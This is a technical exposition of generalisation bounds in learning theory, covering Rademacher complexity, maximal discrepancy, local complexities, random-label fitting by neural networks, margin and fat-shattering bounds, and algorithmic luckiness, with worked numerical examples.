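A Rademacher bound can never be much worse than a VC bound, because its proof follows the VC proof up to the point where labellings are counted, and one can always finish by counting them. Counting with Massart's lemma gives a factor of 2 under the square root, compared with 1 in the sharper classical inequality, so the bound is at most about 40% larger, plus the confidence terms. Bartlett and Mendelson also use a more refined argument to show that the complexity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C(S)/m}$, where $C(S)$ is the sample VC dimension. This bound has no logarithmic factor.

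The Rademacher bound can be far better when the labellings are close together. Suppose the class contains every hypothesis that labels at most 100 inputs positive and the rest negative. It shatters any 100 points, so both its VC dimension and its sample VC dimension are 100. For $m = 10{,}000$ distinct inputs, Sauer's lemma gives $\ln T(S) \le 560$, and Massart's lemma then gives a complexity of at most 0.335. The exact complexity is only 0.02, because a hypothesis can differ from the all-negative rule on at most 100 labels, and each difference adds at most $2/m$ to its score.

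Massart's lemma can also account for this. Subtracting the all-negative labelling from every vector does not change the expected maximum, because the random signs average to zero. The shifted vectors have length at most 20 instead of 100, which lowers the bound from 0.335 to 0.067.

The table gives penalties for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence. The complexities for linear classifiers are upper bounds from Sauer's and Massart's lemmas, and the other two are exact.

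| Class and sample | Complexity | Rademacher bound | Empirical shatter-count bound | Worst-case VC bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.016 | 0.057 | 0.17 | 0.038 |
| Linear, 1,000 features, rank 10 | 0.126 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Linear, 1,000 features, rank 28 | 0.196 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| At most 100 positive inputs | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

For the linear classifiers, the direct argument from the sample VC dimension gave almost the same values, 0.17 and 0.23. The values are close because both methods rely on Sauer's lemma.

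### Maximal discrepancy

The largest difference in error between two halves of the training sample, to which Vapnik, Levin and LeCun fitted a curve, can serve as a penalty by itself. Bartlett and colleagues call it the maximal discrepancy and define it as

$$\hat D_S(H) = \max_{h \in H}\big(\hat L^{(1)}(h) - \hat L^{(2)}(h)\big),$$

where $\hat L^{(1)}$ and $\hat L^{(2)}$ are the error rates on the two halves of the $m$ examples. The learner finds the maximum by the same label-flipping method as in the 1994 experiment.

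The discrepancy works as a penalty because the expected value of $\Phi(S)$ is at most the expected discrepancy. In the ghost-sample step, the sum over $m$ pairs of examples splits into two sums over $m/2$ pairs. Maximising each sum separately gives two terms, and each has half the expected discrepancy of a sample of size $m$. As Bartlett and Mendelson state the result, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every hypothesis satisfies

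$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat L_S(h) + \hat D_S(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The logarithm contains $1/\delta$ instead of $2/\delta$ because the proof applies McDiarmid's inequality only once, to $\Phi(S) - \hat D_S(H)$. The same argument works for Rademacher complexity.

Unlike Rademacher complexity, the discrepancy depends on the true labels. For thresholds with 10,000 examples, it averages about 0.013 if every label is positive and about 0.016 if each label is set by a coin flip. The penalty is about 0.05 in both cases.

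Bartlett and colleagues note that the theorem still applies if the training algorithm searches only part of the class, since that part can be treated as the whole class. The algorithm must search the same part whatever the labels are. A search that stalls in different places on the true and reversed labels fails this condition and may underestimate the discrepancy.

### Guarantees for model selection

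Both penalties can replace the VC penalty in structural risk minimisation, with a small extra charge for the position $k$ of a class in the list. Let $L_k^*$ be the lowest true error in $H_k$. For maximal discrepancy, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the expected true error of the result is at most

$$\min_k\left[L_k^* + \mathbb{E}\,\hat D_S(H_k) + 4.59\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{m}}\right] + \frac{4.70}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

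With $\hat R_S(H_k)$ as the penalty, 4.59 becomes 3 and 4.70 becomes 2.77. For 10,000 examples, the final term is 0.047 for the discrepancy and 0.028 for Rademacher complexity. Such results are called oracle inequalities, because the learner does almost as well as if an oracle had told it which class best balances $L_k^*$ and the expected penalty. The learner needs no separate validation set.

In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, Koltchinskii independently proposed a penalty that uses a single draw of the random signs and applies them to mistakes instead of labels. His oracle inequality bounds the learner's error using an ideal penalty, the expected largest difference between training error and true error in the class. The excess over the best possible error is at most five times this ideal penalty, plus terms of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, for whichever class gives the smallest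 total. If the classes have finite VC dimensions $d_k$, the ideal penalty is at most of order $\sqrt{d_k/m}$. No method can achieve a better rate for every distribution, and the usual form of structural risk minimisation is worse by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln m}$.

### Computing the complexity

The definition averages over all $2^m$ patterns of signs, and each pattern requires a separate minimisation of training error, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out. The learner can avoid the averaging by drawing one pattern of signs and using the best score on it. The bound still holds with the same constants, because changing one input together with its sign alters the best score by at most $2/m$, the same limit as in step 3.

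The harder problem is minimising the training error on those random labels, which is NP-hard for some classes. As with the discrepancy, training that stops short of the minimum gives too small a value. If the lowest possible error on the random labels is 40% but training only reaches 45%, the computed complexity is 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the bound may fail. Using an upper limit on the complexity instead, such as the one from Massart's lemma, keeps the bound valid.

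Bartlett and Mendelson also bound the complexity of large classes built from simple ones. For example, weighted averages of hypotheses have exactly the same complexity as the hypotheses, because the average that best fits random labels puts all its weight on one hypothesis. A learner could therefore compute the complexity of averaged thresholds by checking each cut-off for a single threshold. This holds for the real-valued averages, but taking their signs, as a voting classifier does, can produce a much richer class.

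### Local Rademacher complexity

The penalties above cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$. Even a class of two opposite hypotheses, $h$ and $-h$, has a complexity of about $0.8/\sqrt{m}$. Yet when some hypothesis in a class of finite VC dimension has zero error, the true error of a consistent learner falls roughly as $1/m$. The complexity is too large because it is computed over the whole class, including hypotheses with high error that a sensible learner would not return.

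Lugosi and Wegkamp (2004), in *Complexity Regularization via Localized Random Penalties*, compute the complexity only over hypotheses whose training error is at most a cut-off, equal to 16 times the lowest training error in the class plus a term that depends on the shatter count. When the best error in the class is zero, the learner's error is then of order $\ln T(S)/m$, up to a logarithm of the sample size. Because of the constants, the cut-off has an effect only on large samples. For thresholds with 10,000 examples, the added term is about 2.9, so the cut-off excludes nothing, and it starts to exclude hypotheses only at about 32,000 examples.

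Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2004), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, derive the right cut-off from the complexity itself. They use the fact that the variance of a hypothesis's 0-1 loss is at most its true error. With 10,000 examples, the training error of a hypothesis with true error 0.001 has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, compared with 0.005 for one with true error 0.5.

Let $\psi(r)$ be an upper limit on the expected complexity of the mistakes of all hypotheses with true error at most $r$. The function $\psi$ must not decrease as $r$ grows, and $\psi(r)/\sqrt{r}$ must not increase. If the learner's error is known to be at most $r$, only these hypotheses matter, and their complexity gives a smaller limit of order $\psi(r)$. Repeating the argument lowers the limit until it reaches the fixed point $r^*$, where $\psi(r^*) = r^*$. The theorem says that, for any $K > 1$, with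 probability at least $1-\delta$ every hypothesis satisfies

$$L(h) \;\le\; \frac{K}{K-1}\hat L_S(h) + 704K\,r^* + \frac{(11 + 26K)\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

Suppose the correct rule is a threshold. A threshold with true error at most $r$ is wrong only between its own cut-off and the correct one. On each side of the correct cut-off, an average of at most $rm$ sample points lie where such a threshold could be wrong. A random-walk argument then gives $\psi(r) = \sqrt{2r/m}$, and solving $r = \sqrt{2r/m}$ gives $r^* = 2/m$. With 10,000 examples, this fixed point is 0.0002. Applying $\psi$ repeatedly from $r = 1$ gives 0.014, 0.0017 and 0.0006, and comes within 1% of the fixed point after ten steps.

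The rate is much better, but the constant is large. With no training mistakes, $K = 2$ and 95% confidence, the bound is about $3{,}000/m$, or 0.30 for 10,000 examples. The global bound is 0.057 for the same number of examples, and it remains smaller up to about 280,000 examples. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson also prove a version with 6 in place of 704, which requires $\psi$ to cover a somewhat larger set of functions. For any class of VC dimension $d$, they show that the complexity term is of order $d\ln(m/d)/m$.

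### Fast rates with noisy labels

The factor $K/(K-1)$ makes this theorem unhelpful when the best hypothesis has a substantial error. If the training error is 0.1 and $K = 2$, the bound starts at 0.2. Studying the excess error $L(h) - L(h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the best hypothesis in the class, avoids this problem. This requires the variance of the difference between the mistakes of $h$ and $h^*$ to be at most a constant $B$ times the excess error.

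Whether this condition holds depends on the noise. Suppose $h^*$ gives the correct label for every input, but each recorded label is wrong with probability $\eta < 1/2$, independently of the input. If $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the excess error is $(1-2\eta)p$ and the variance is at most $p$, so the condition holds with $B = 1/(1-2\eta)$. With 10% noise, $B$ is 1.25, and the excess error of a learner that minimises training error is again of order $d\ln(m/d)/m$, although the constant depends on $\eta$. With 49% noise, $B$ is 50. Mammen and Tsybakov studied intermediate cases, in which the noise approaches 50% only on a small share of inputs. The rate then lies between $1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/m$. Without any condition on the noise, the excess error is of order $\sqrt{L(h^*)\,r^*} + r^*$, which falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$ if $L(h^*)$ is positive.

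The fixed point $r^*$ depends on the unknown distribution, so Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson estimate it by replacing true errors with training errors and random draws with the actual sample. They prove that the resulting $\hat r^*$ is within a constant factor of $r^*$ with high probability, though the factor can be as large as 3,969. Their data-dependent theorem for excess error also requires a convex class of real-valued functions, so it does not directly cover classifiers that output only $+1$ or $-1$.

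It does cover regression with a limit on the size of the weights, where $\hat r^*$ is easy to bound. Let $\hat\lambda_1 \ge \hat\lambda_2 \ge \ldots$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between training inputs, divided by $m$. If no input is longer than 1, then up to a constant

$$\hat r^* \;\le\; \min_{0 \le k \le m}\left(\frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i>k}\hat\lambda_i}\right).$$

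Choosing $k = 0$ gives at most $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples. If the inputs lie in a 10-dimensional subspace except for tiny noise in 990 other directions, choosing $k = 10$ gives about 0.001. The noise raises the rank to 1,000 but hardly changes the eigenvalues.

### Classes that fit random labels

If a class can fit every labelling of the training sample, its Rademacher complexity is 1 and the bound is vacuous. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary large neural networks on standard image data with random labels. Many fitted the labels perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues expected their Rademacher complexity to be about 1. According to the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels, and the networks could also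 fit images whose pixels had been shuffled.

On the original labels, the same networks classify new images well. Rademacher complexity cannot distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on the class and the inputs. A tighter proof would not help, because a uniform bound that uses only the class and the inputs must allow for the gap on random labels, even when the actual labels follow a simple rule. With two equally likely random labels and no training mistakes, the true error is 0.5 and so is the gap. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) similarly shows that half the Rademacher complexity equals the gap on purely random labels.

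Considering only hypotheses with small error does not help either. A class that can fit every labelling can also make mistakes on any chosen fraction $r$ of the sample and nowhere else. The complexity of those mistakes is about $r$ for every $r$ up to one half, so the fixed point is at least about one half.

One response is to limit the class through regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, but the 2018 survey reports that networks can generalise well without it. Other researchers have looked for training methods that cannot fit random labels. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) tests self-adaptive training, which gradually moves the training labels towards the network's own predictions. On random labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the measured complexity fell towards 0 as the training set grew. This is evidence about the training method,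 but it does not establish a bound, because the definition requires the best match among all the networks that training could produce from any labels, and a run on one set of random labels may not find it.

More recent work uses random labels to estimate complexity. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) trains a network to predict the true labels and a set of random labels at the same time. The network's accuracy on the random labels is the estimate, and penalising that accuracy discourages memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) develops the same approach, because computing the exact complexity of modern networks is infeasible. Ordinary training may not find the best possible fit to the random labels, so these estimates are only lower bounds on that fit and cannot replace $\hat R_S(H)$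 in the theorem.

In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) still list the generalisation of such networks among the central open questions of learning theory. They suggest that the answer depends on how a network is trained and on which solution training tends to find among the many that fit the data.

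## Margins and scale-sensitive dimensions

Many classifiers, including linear ones, compute a real number $f(x)$ and predict its sign. Exact shattering depends only on the sign, so a value of $10^{-9}$ counts the same as a value of 1. That is why tiny noise raised the effective VC dimension of inputs near a 10-dimensional subspace from 10 to 1,000. Scale-sensitive dimensions count a labelling only if the values of $f$ produce it by at least a chosen margin.

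### Shattering with a margin

The margin of $f$ on a labelled example $(x, y)$ is $y\,f(x)$, which is positive when the predicted sign is correct. For $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with $w$ of length 1, it is the distance from $x$ to the boundary, with a minus sign if $x$ is on the wrong side. The margin of a classifier on a sample is its smallest margin on any example.

Let $F$ be a class of real-valued functions and let $\gamma > 0$. The class $\gamma$-shatters the points $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ if there are fixed offsets $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ such that, for every choice of signs $y_i$, some $f$ in $F$ satisfies

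$$y_i\,(f(x_i) - r_i) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for all } i.$$

The fat-shattering dimension $\mathrm{fat}(\gamma)$, which Kearns and Schapire introduced in 1994, is the size of the largest set that $F$ $\gamma$-shatters. It never increases as $\gamma$ grows.

From here on, let $F$ be the class of linear functions $w \cdot x$ with $\|w\| \le 1$. This bound on $\|w\|$ matters here, although it did not for exact shattering, because scaling up $w$ enlarges every margin. Allowing nonzero offsets does not let linear functions shatter more points. If $w_+$ produces one choice of signs with margin $\gamma$ and $w_-$ produces the opposite choice with the same margin and offsets, then $(w_+ - w_-)/2$ produces the first choice with margin $\gamma$ and all offsets zero.

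Suppose 11 noisy inputs $x_i$ each lie within a distance $\nu$ of a 10-dimensional subspace. Their projections onto the subspace are linearly dependent, so some combination of them with coefficients $a_i$, not all zero, vanishes. If $w$ achieved margin $\gamma$ on the labels $y_i = \mathrm{sign}(a_i)$, then $\sum a_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$ would be at least $\gamma \sum |a_i|$. But the sum is at most $\nu \sum |a_i|$, because only the displacements from the subspace contribute to it. So no set of 11 such inputs is $\gamma$-shattered when $\nu < \gamma$. For example, if noise moves inputs off the subspace by at most $10^{-9}$, the fat-shattering dimension is still at most 10 for every $\gamma > 10^{-9}$.

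### The ratio of radius to margin

If no input is longer than $R$, then

$$\mathrm{fat}(\gamma) \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

To prove this, suppose $F$ $\gamma$-shatters $k$ inputs. For each choice of signs, summing the $k$ margins gives $k\gamma \le w \cdot \sum y_i x_i$, which is at most the length of $\sum y_i x_i$. The squared length of that sum, averaged over all choices of signs, is $\sum \|x_i\|^2 \le kR^2$. At least one choice therefore gives a sum of length at most $\sqrt{k}\,R$, so $k\gamma \le \sqrt{k}\,R$ and $k \le R^2/\gamma^2$. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the class can $\gamma$-shatter at most 100 points, however many features there are.

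The same averaging argument limits the Rademacher complexity of $F$ to $R/\sqrt{m}$. To turn this into a bound on the true error, define the margin error $\hat L_\gamma(f)$ as the fraction of training examples with margin below $\gamma$. Between the 0-1 loss and the margin error lies the ramp loss, which is 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins of at least $\gamma$, and a straight line in between. The line has slope $1/\gamma$, so the complexity of the ramp loss is at most $R/(\gamma\sqrt{m})$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ therefore satisfies

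$$L(f) \;\le\; \hat L_\gamma(f) + \frac{2R}{\gamma\sqrt{m}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For $R/\gamma = 10$ and 10,000 examples, the penalty at 95% confidence is 0.24, provided the user fixes $\gamma$ before seeing the data. To choose $\gamma$ afterwards, the user can list 100 margins in advance, each 5% smaller than the last, and divide $\delta$ equally among them. This raises the penalty to at most 0.27.

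### Why the ordinary VC theorem does not apply

A common but faulty shortcut gives a similar number by treating the separators with margin at least $\gamma$ as a class of VC dimension about $(R/\gamma)^2$ and using that dimension in the classical bound. With a dimension of 101 and no training mistakes, a standard version of that bound gives 0.26.

This set of separators depends on the sample, as the memoriser's class does. Every linear classifier has a large margin on some samples, so the class fixed before seeing the data contains all linear classifiers. Its VC dimension is the number of features.

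Support vector machines look for the linear separator with the largest margin, often after mapping the inputs into a space with more dimensions. In a 1998 tutorial, Burges notes that the original argument that they carry out structural risk minimisation is known to be flawed, because the data determine the hierarchy of classes. He also points out a subtler gap in the argument, which excludes training points from the strip around the boundary even though new points can fall there and the classifier has to label them.

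Burges constructs a class to which the VC argument does apply. A gap-tolerant classifier consists of a ball and a strip between two parallel hyperplanes. It labels points that are inside the ball and outside the strip, and every other point counts as correct. If the ball's diameter is at most $D$ and the strip's width is at least $M$, the VC dimension in $p$ dimensions is at most $\min(\lceil D^2/M^2\rceil, p) + 1$. The user can fix $D$ and $M$ in advance, so the classical theorem holds. However, it limits only the mistakes outside the strip, so if 30% of new inputs fall inside the strip, the theorem does not bound the error on them.

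Vapnik's 1998 book avoids the problem in another way. According to Win-Vector, its proof that a large margin implies a low VC dimension covers only the case where the user also has a "working sample", the unlabelled inputs that the classifier will label. A later theorem in the book omits this condition, and Win-Vector finds no proof there that justifies this.

### The 1998 repair

In their 1998 luckiness article, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues gave a valid argument that uses the margin as the measure of luck. They counted the whole class $F$ at a coarse resolution instead of treating the large-margin separators as a separate class.

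For a fixed $\gamma$ and a fixed double sample of $2m$ points, consisting of $S$ and a ghost sample, a finite cover is a finite set of functions such that every $f$ in $F$ is within $\gamma/2$ of some member $g$ at all $2m$ points. If $f$ has margin at least $\gamma$ on $S$, then $g$ has margin above $\gamma/2$ there. Wherever $f$ makes a mistake on the ghost sample, $g$ has margin below $\gamma/2$. So if $f$ makes many mistakes on the ghost sample, $g$ has margin below $\gamma/2$ at many points, all of them in the ghost sample, which is unlikely under a random split. The union bound is taken over the cover, which depends on the $2m$ points but not on how they are split.

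The size of the cover depends on the fat-shattering dimension at a quarter of its resolution, which is $\gamma/8$. As Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1998), in *Robust Bounds on Generalization from the Margin Distribution*, restate the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$ a classifier that labels all $m$ examples correctly with margin $\gamma$ has

$$L(f) \;\le\; \frac{2}{m}\left(k\,\log_2\frac{8\mathrm{e}m}{k}\,\log_2(32m) + \log_2\frac{8m}{\delta}\right), \qquad k = \mathrm{fat}(\gamma/8).$$

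The last logarithm includes a correction for choosing $\gamma$ based on the sample. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini call $k$ an "effective VC dimension" because it replaces the VC dimension in the bound. Here, $k$ is not a percentile of the sample VC dimension.

For linear functions, $k$ can be as large as $64(R/\gamma)^2$. With $R/\gamma = 10$ and 10,000 examples, this gives a bound of 119, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 71 million examples. Even the largest possible margin, $\gamma = R$, gives 2.75 for 10,000 examples. The Rademacher penalty is 0.24, so most of this looseness comes from the proof. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* also improves on the 1998 result, by a factor of $\log(m)^2$ in the sample size and with constants of 9 or 18 instead of about 1,000.

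The perceptron gives a still smaller bound. It starts with $w = 0$ and adds $y_i x_i$ to $w$ each time it misclassifies example $i$. Suppose some unit vector $u$ separates the sample with margin $\gamma$. Each update increases $w \cdot u$ by at least $\gamma$ and the squared length of $w$ by at most $R^2$. After $t$ updates, $t\gamma \le \sqrt{t}\,R$, so $t \le (R/\gamma)^2$. *From Margin To Sparsity* (Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson) uses this limit on the number of updates to bound the error. If $R/\gamma = 10$, at most 100 examples determine the classifier. There are about $10^{242}$ ways to choose 100 examples from a sample of 10,000, and the remaining 9,900 serve as a test set, so a union bound limits the true error to about 0.057. The perceptron's own margin may be tiny, because only $u$ has to separate the sample with margin $\gamma$.

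Even an invalid bound can help choose between models. Burges trained support vector machines on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using different kernel widths (the width sets how far each training example's influence extends), and computed the shortcut's bound from $D^2/M^2$. In the case he plots, the bound was about 100 times the test error, but both were lowest at the same width. For the digits 2 to 9, the squared width that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the best one.

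### Fat-shattering on the sample

The 1998 theorem uses the largest $\gamma/8$-shattered set anywhere in the input space. Antos, Kégl and colleagues (2002), in *Data-dependent margin-based generalization bounds for classification*, replace it with $d(S)$, the size of the largest subset of the training inputs that $F$ $\gamma/8$-shatters. Every subset of a $\gamma$-shattered set is itself $\gamma$-shattered, so the concentration inequality for the sample VC dimension covers this quantity too. For a fixed $\gamma$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

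$$L(f) \;\le\; \hat L_\gamma(f) + \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(9\,d(S) + 12.5\ln\frac{8}{\delta}\right)\ln\frac{32\mathrm{e}m}{d(S)}\,\ln(128m)}.$$

Measuring the dimension on the sample does not make this bound much looser than a worst-case one. With a million examples and a dimension of 100, the penalty is 0.50, compared with 0.55 in the worst-case theorem that Antos and colleagues quote. But the logarithms are large enough that, with 10,000 examples, the penalty exceeds 1 even if $d(S) = 1$.

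How much smaller $d(S)$ is than the worst case depends on how the inputs are spread. Antos and colleagues study weighted averages of one-dimensional functions that rise or fall in a straight line between two constant levels, with slope at most $2\alpha$. This class $\gamma$-shatters a set of points on a line exactly when the reciprocals of the gaps between neighbouring points add up to at most $\alpha/\gamma$. If the inputs can lie anywhere, the points can be as far apart as necessary, so the worst-case dimension is the sample size. If the inputs must lie in an interval of length 1 and $\alpha/\gamma = 10{,}000$, the worst-case dimension is 101, which is reached when the points are equally spaced. If all the training inputs fall in an interval of length 0.01, the dimension on the sample is at most 11.

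In simulations by Antos and colleagues with 1,000 points drawn uniformly from the unit interval, the dimension on the sample was about 20% below the worst case when $\alpha/\gamma$ was large. The reduction was greater when the points were concentrated in two clusters. For this class, an algorithm computes $d(S)$ exactly in time proportional to $m^2 d(S)$. For functions of several variables with a limited slope, exact computation is NP-hard, so they use a greedy algorithm that gives upper and lower limits on the dimension. The generalisation bound remains valid when the upper limit is used in place of the exact value.

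### The margin-adapted dimension

For linear classifiers, the number of features $p$ and the ratio $(R/\gamma)^2$ each lead to a bound, but both can be far too large. If a few directions have high variance and many have low variance, the high-variance directions make the norm large and the low-variance ones make the dimension large. Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2013), in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, combine the two measures. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \ldots \ge \lambda_p$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[xx^{\mathsf T}]$, which are the variances in its principal directions if the inputs have mean zero. The margin-adapted dimension is

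$$k_\gamma = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i > k} \lambda_i \le \gamma^2 k\Big\}.$$

This dimension counts $k$ directions in full and measures the rest by their total variance. It is at most $p$, and at most the norm term $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/\gamma^2$ rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose ten directions have variance 1, another 990 have variance 0.0001, and the margin is 0.1, so $\gamma^2 = 0.01$. For $k = 10$, the remaining variance is $990 \times 0.0001 = 0.099$, which is below $\gamma^2 k = 0.1$. For $k = 9$, the remaining variance is 1.099, which is above 0.09. So $k_\gamma = 10$, while the number of features is 1,000 and the norm term is about 1,010. The table shows what happens as the variance in the 990 weak directions grows.

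| Variance in each weak direction | Number of features | Norm term | Margin-adapted dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,990 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 991 |

The upper bound holds for every distribution. A learner that minimises the margin error on the sample needs at most on the order of $k_\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, for its true error to be within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest margin error that any $f$ in $F$ achieves under $D$. The proof splits $w$ into two parts. The complexity of the part in the $k_\gamma$ strongest directions depends on the number of those directions, and the complexity of the part in the other directions depends on the variance in them. The constants are unspecified, so the table gives relative sample sizes but no numerical bounds on the error.

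The lower bound requires stronger assumptions about the distribution. The inputs must have independent components along some set of perpendicular directions, each with mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian whose standard deviation is a fixed multiple of the component's own. Mean-zero Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a box centred at the origin both meet these conditions. For such distributions, Sabato and colleagues prove that some learner of this kind needs at least $\beta k_\gamma - C$ examples to bring its true error within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest margin error with probability above 3/4, provided that this true error would be below one half. The constants $\beta$ and $C$ depend only on the multiple. The two bounds depend on $k_\gamma$ in the same way but on $\varepsilon$ differently, so they describe the sample size best for moderate error rates.

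The lower bound starts from a sample that $F$ $\gamma$-shatters with zero offsets. If the sample is split into halves $S$ and $S'$, some $f \in F$ has margin $\gamma$ on all of $S$ and gets every label in $S'$ wrong by at least $\gamma$, so $-f$ has margin $\gamma$ on all of $S'$. At most one of $f$ and $-f$ is correct at any input, so at least one of them has true error at least one half. A learner trained only on the half where that function has margin $\gamma$ may return it. Sabato and colleagues then show that samples of a size proportional to $k_\gamma$ are $\gamma$-shattered with substantial probability.

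Outside this family of distributions, the eigenvalues may not determine the sample size. Sabato and colleagues construct two distributions with the same covariance matrix and a margin of 1. The first requires a number of examples proportional to $p$, while five are enough for the second at 95% confidence. Under the second distribution, half of the inputs are zero in every coordinate except the one that determines the label, and a single such input identifies the correct $w$.

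$k_\gamma$ also does not measure how hard a problem is for other learning methods. When the two classes are spherical Gaussian clouds with unit variance and centres $2v$ apart, minimising the margin error takes on the order of $p/v^2$ examples. Estimating the two centres and assigning each point to the nearer one takes on the order of $p/v^4$ examples, if $v$ is large and $p$ is much larger than $v^4$.

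### Noisy labels

Bounds that use the margin error assume that most training examples have a large margin. Steinwart, in *Which data-dependent bounds are suitable for SVM's?* (2002), objects that label noise can make this false for a classifier that predicts as well as possible. He mainly considers the support vector machine that penalises the square of each example's shortfall from a margin of 1. If the kernel is flexible enough and the weight penalty shrinks slowly as the training set grows, the machine's output at almost all training inputs approaches $2P(+1 \mid x) - 1$, where $P(+1 \mid x)$ is the probability that the label is positive, so noisier labels lead to smaller margins.

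In his simplest example, the inputs are $-1$ and $1$, equally likely, and the label equals the input with probability, say, 0.7. The fitted function is at most about $0.4x$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, every training example counts as a margin error, so the bound exceeds 1 for large samples, even though the classifier's true error is 0.3, the lowest possible.

Dividing $f$ by the length of its weight vector fixes the problem in this example. It changes no predictions and gives $f(x) = x$, whose margin error at $\gamma = 0.5$ is 0.3. With 10,000 examples, the Rademacher bound is then 0.38.

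Rescaling is not enough when noise varies between inputs. Suppose half of the inputs have clean labels and the other half have labels that are wrong 40% of the time. The fitted function is close to 1 or $-1$ on the clean half and to 0.2 or $-0.2$ on the noisy half. The true error is 0.2, but the margin error at $\gamma = 0.5$ is 0.5. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.1 reduces the margin error to 0.2, but it makes the main term of the penalty five times larger, and returning that term to its original size requires 25 times as much data.

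Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini tried to make margin bounds robust by measuring how far each example falls short of the margin $\gamma$. They give each training example its own extra coordinate and lengthen $w$ along these coordinates to make up the shortfalls, which doesn't affect predictions on new inputs. If $\Delta^2$ is the sum of the squared shortfalls, the complexity term becomes about $65\,[(R+\Delta)^2 + 2.25R\Delta]/\gamma^2$. This works for a few outliers. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, $\Delta^2$ grows in proportion to the sample size $m$, so dividing the complexity term by $m$ no longer makes it shrink. Steinwart proves that a bound of this type becomes trivial on noisy problems as the sample grows, if the weight penalty decreases slowly enough.

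The objection is much weaker for the more common support vector machine, which penalises the shortfall itself instead of its square. Its output approaches 1 or $-1$ even where labels are noisy, so in the example with varying noise, the margin error at $\gamma = 0.5$ would approach 0.2. The exception is inputs whose labels are equally likely to be 1 or $-1$, which can increase the margin error by as much as half their probability. Steinwart expects such inputs to be rare in practice, and considers the size of the penalty in the bound the main problem for this machine. In the theorem he examines, the penalty is about 20 for $R/\gamma = 10$ and 10,000 examples, compared with 0.24 in the Rademacher bound.

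## Bounds over the models that training can reach

Margin bounds still cover every function in the class, including those that the training algorithm would never return. Counting only the functions that one algorithm can return can give a much smaller penalty. Bottou did this for a fixed data set when he counted the error patterns of a network over random splits of 1,000 digits. A bound on the true error needs a similar count on a double sample, half of which is not used for training.

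### Algorithmic luckiness

Herbrich and Williamson, in *Algorithmic Luckiness*, adapt the luckiness framework to a fixed learning algorithm $A$. The luckiness $\Lambda(S)$ scores how favourable the sample is for $A$. Take a double sample of $2m$ examples whose first half is $S$. For every ordering of these examples, train $A$ on the first $m$, and keep the resulting hypothesis if those $m$ examples are at least as lucky as $S$. Let $N$ be the number of different patterns of mistakes that the kept hypotheses make on all $2m$ examples. (For real-valued losses, $N$ is the size of a finite cover of the kept hypotheses.) The smallness condition requires a function $\omega$ such that, for every distribution and every $q$,

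$$P\big(N > \omega(\Lambda(S), m, q)\big) \le q.$$

The bound is the same as in the original framework. For any $b$ chosen in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error of $A(S)$ is at most $(2/m)(b + \log_2(4/\delta))$ if $A$ makes no training mistakes and $\omega(\Lambda(S), m, \delta/4) \le 2^b$. The proof also carries over, with random reorderings of the double sample in place of random splits. It requires the sets of kept hypotheses to be nested, and they are, because the set for a less lucky first half contains the set for a luckier one.

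Suppose that $A$ makes no training mistakes and that 20 of its 10,000 training examples determine its output, as with a support vector machine that has 20 support vectors. If luckiness is defined as minus the number of such examples, every kept hypothesis depends on at most 20 of the 20,000 examples in the double sample, so $b$ is about 228. At 95% confidence, including the correction for reading $b$ from the sample, the true error is at most 0.049, whatever the number of features. A direct argument that treats the other 9,980 examples as a test set gives a bound of 0.015, so using the double sample makes the bound about three times as large here.

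The main application is to maximum-margin linear classifiers. Write the unit weight vector as a combination of training inputs, $w = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j$. Let $r_k$ be the smallest radius at which $k$ balls cover the training inputs, and let $\Gamma$ be the margin after scaling every input to length 1. The luckiness is $-k$ for the smallest $k$ with

$$k \ge \left(\frac{r_k \sum_j |\alpha_j|}{\Gamma}\right)^2, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \omega = \left(\frac{2\mathrm{e}m}{k}\right)^{2k}.$$

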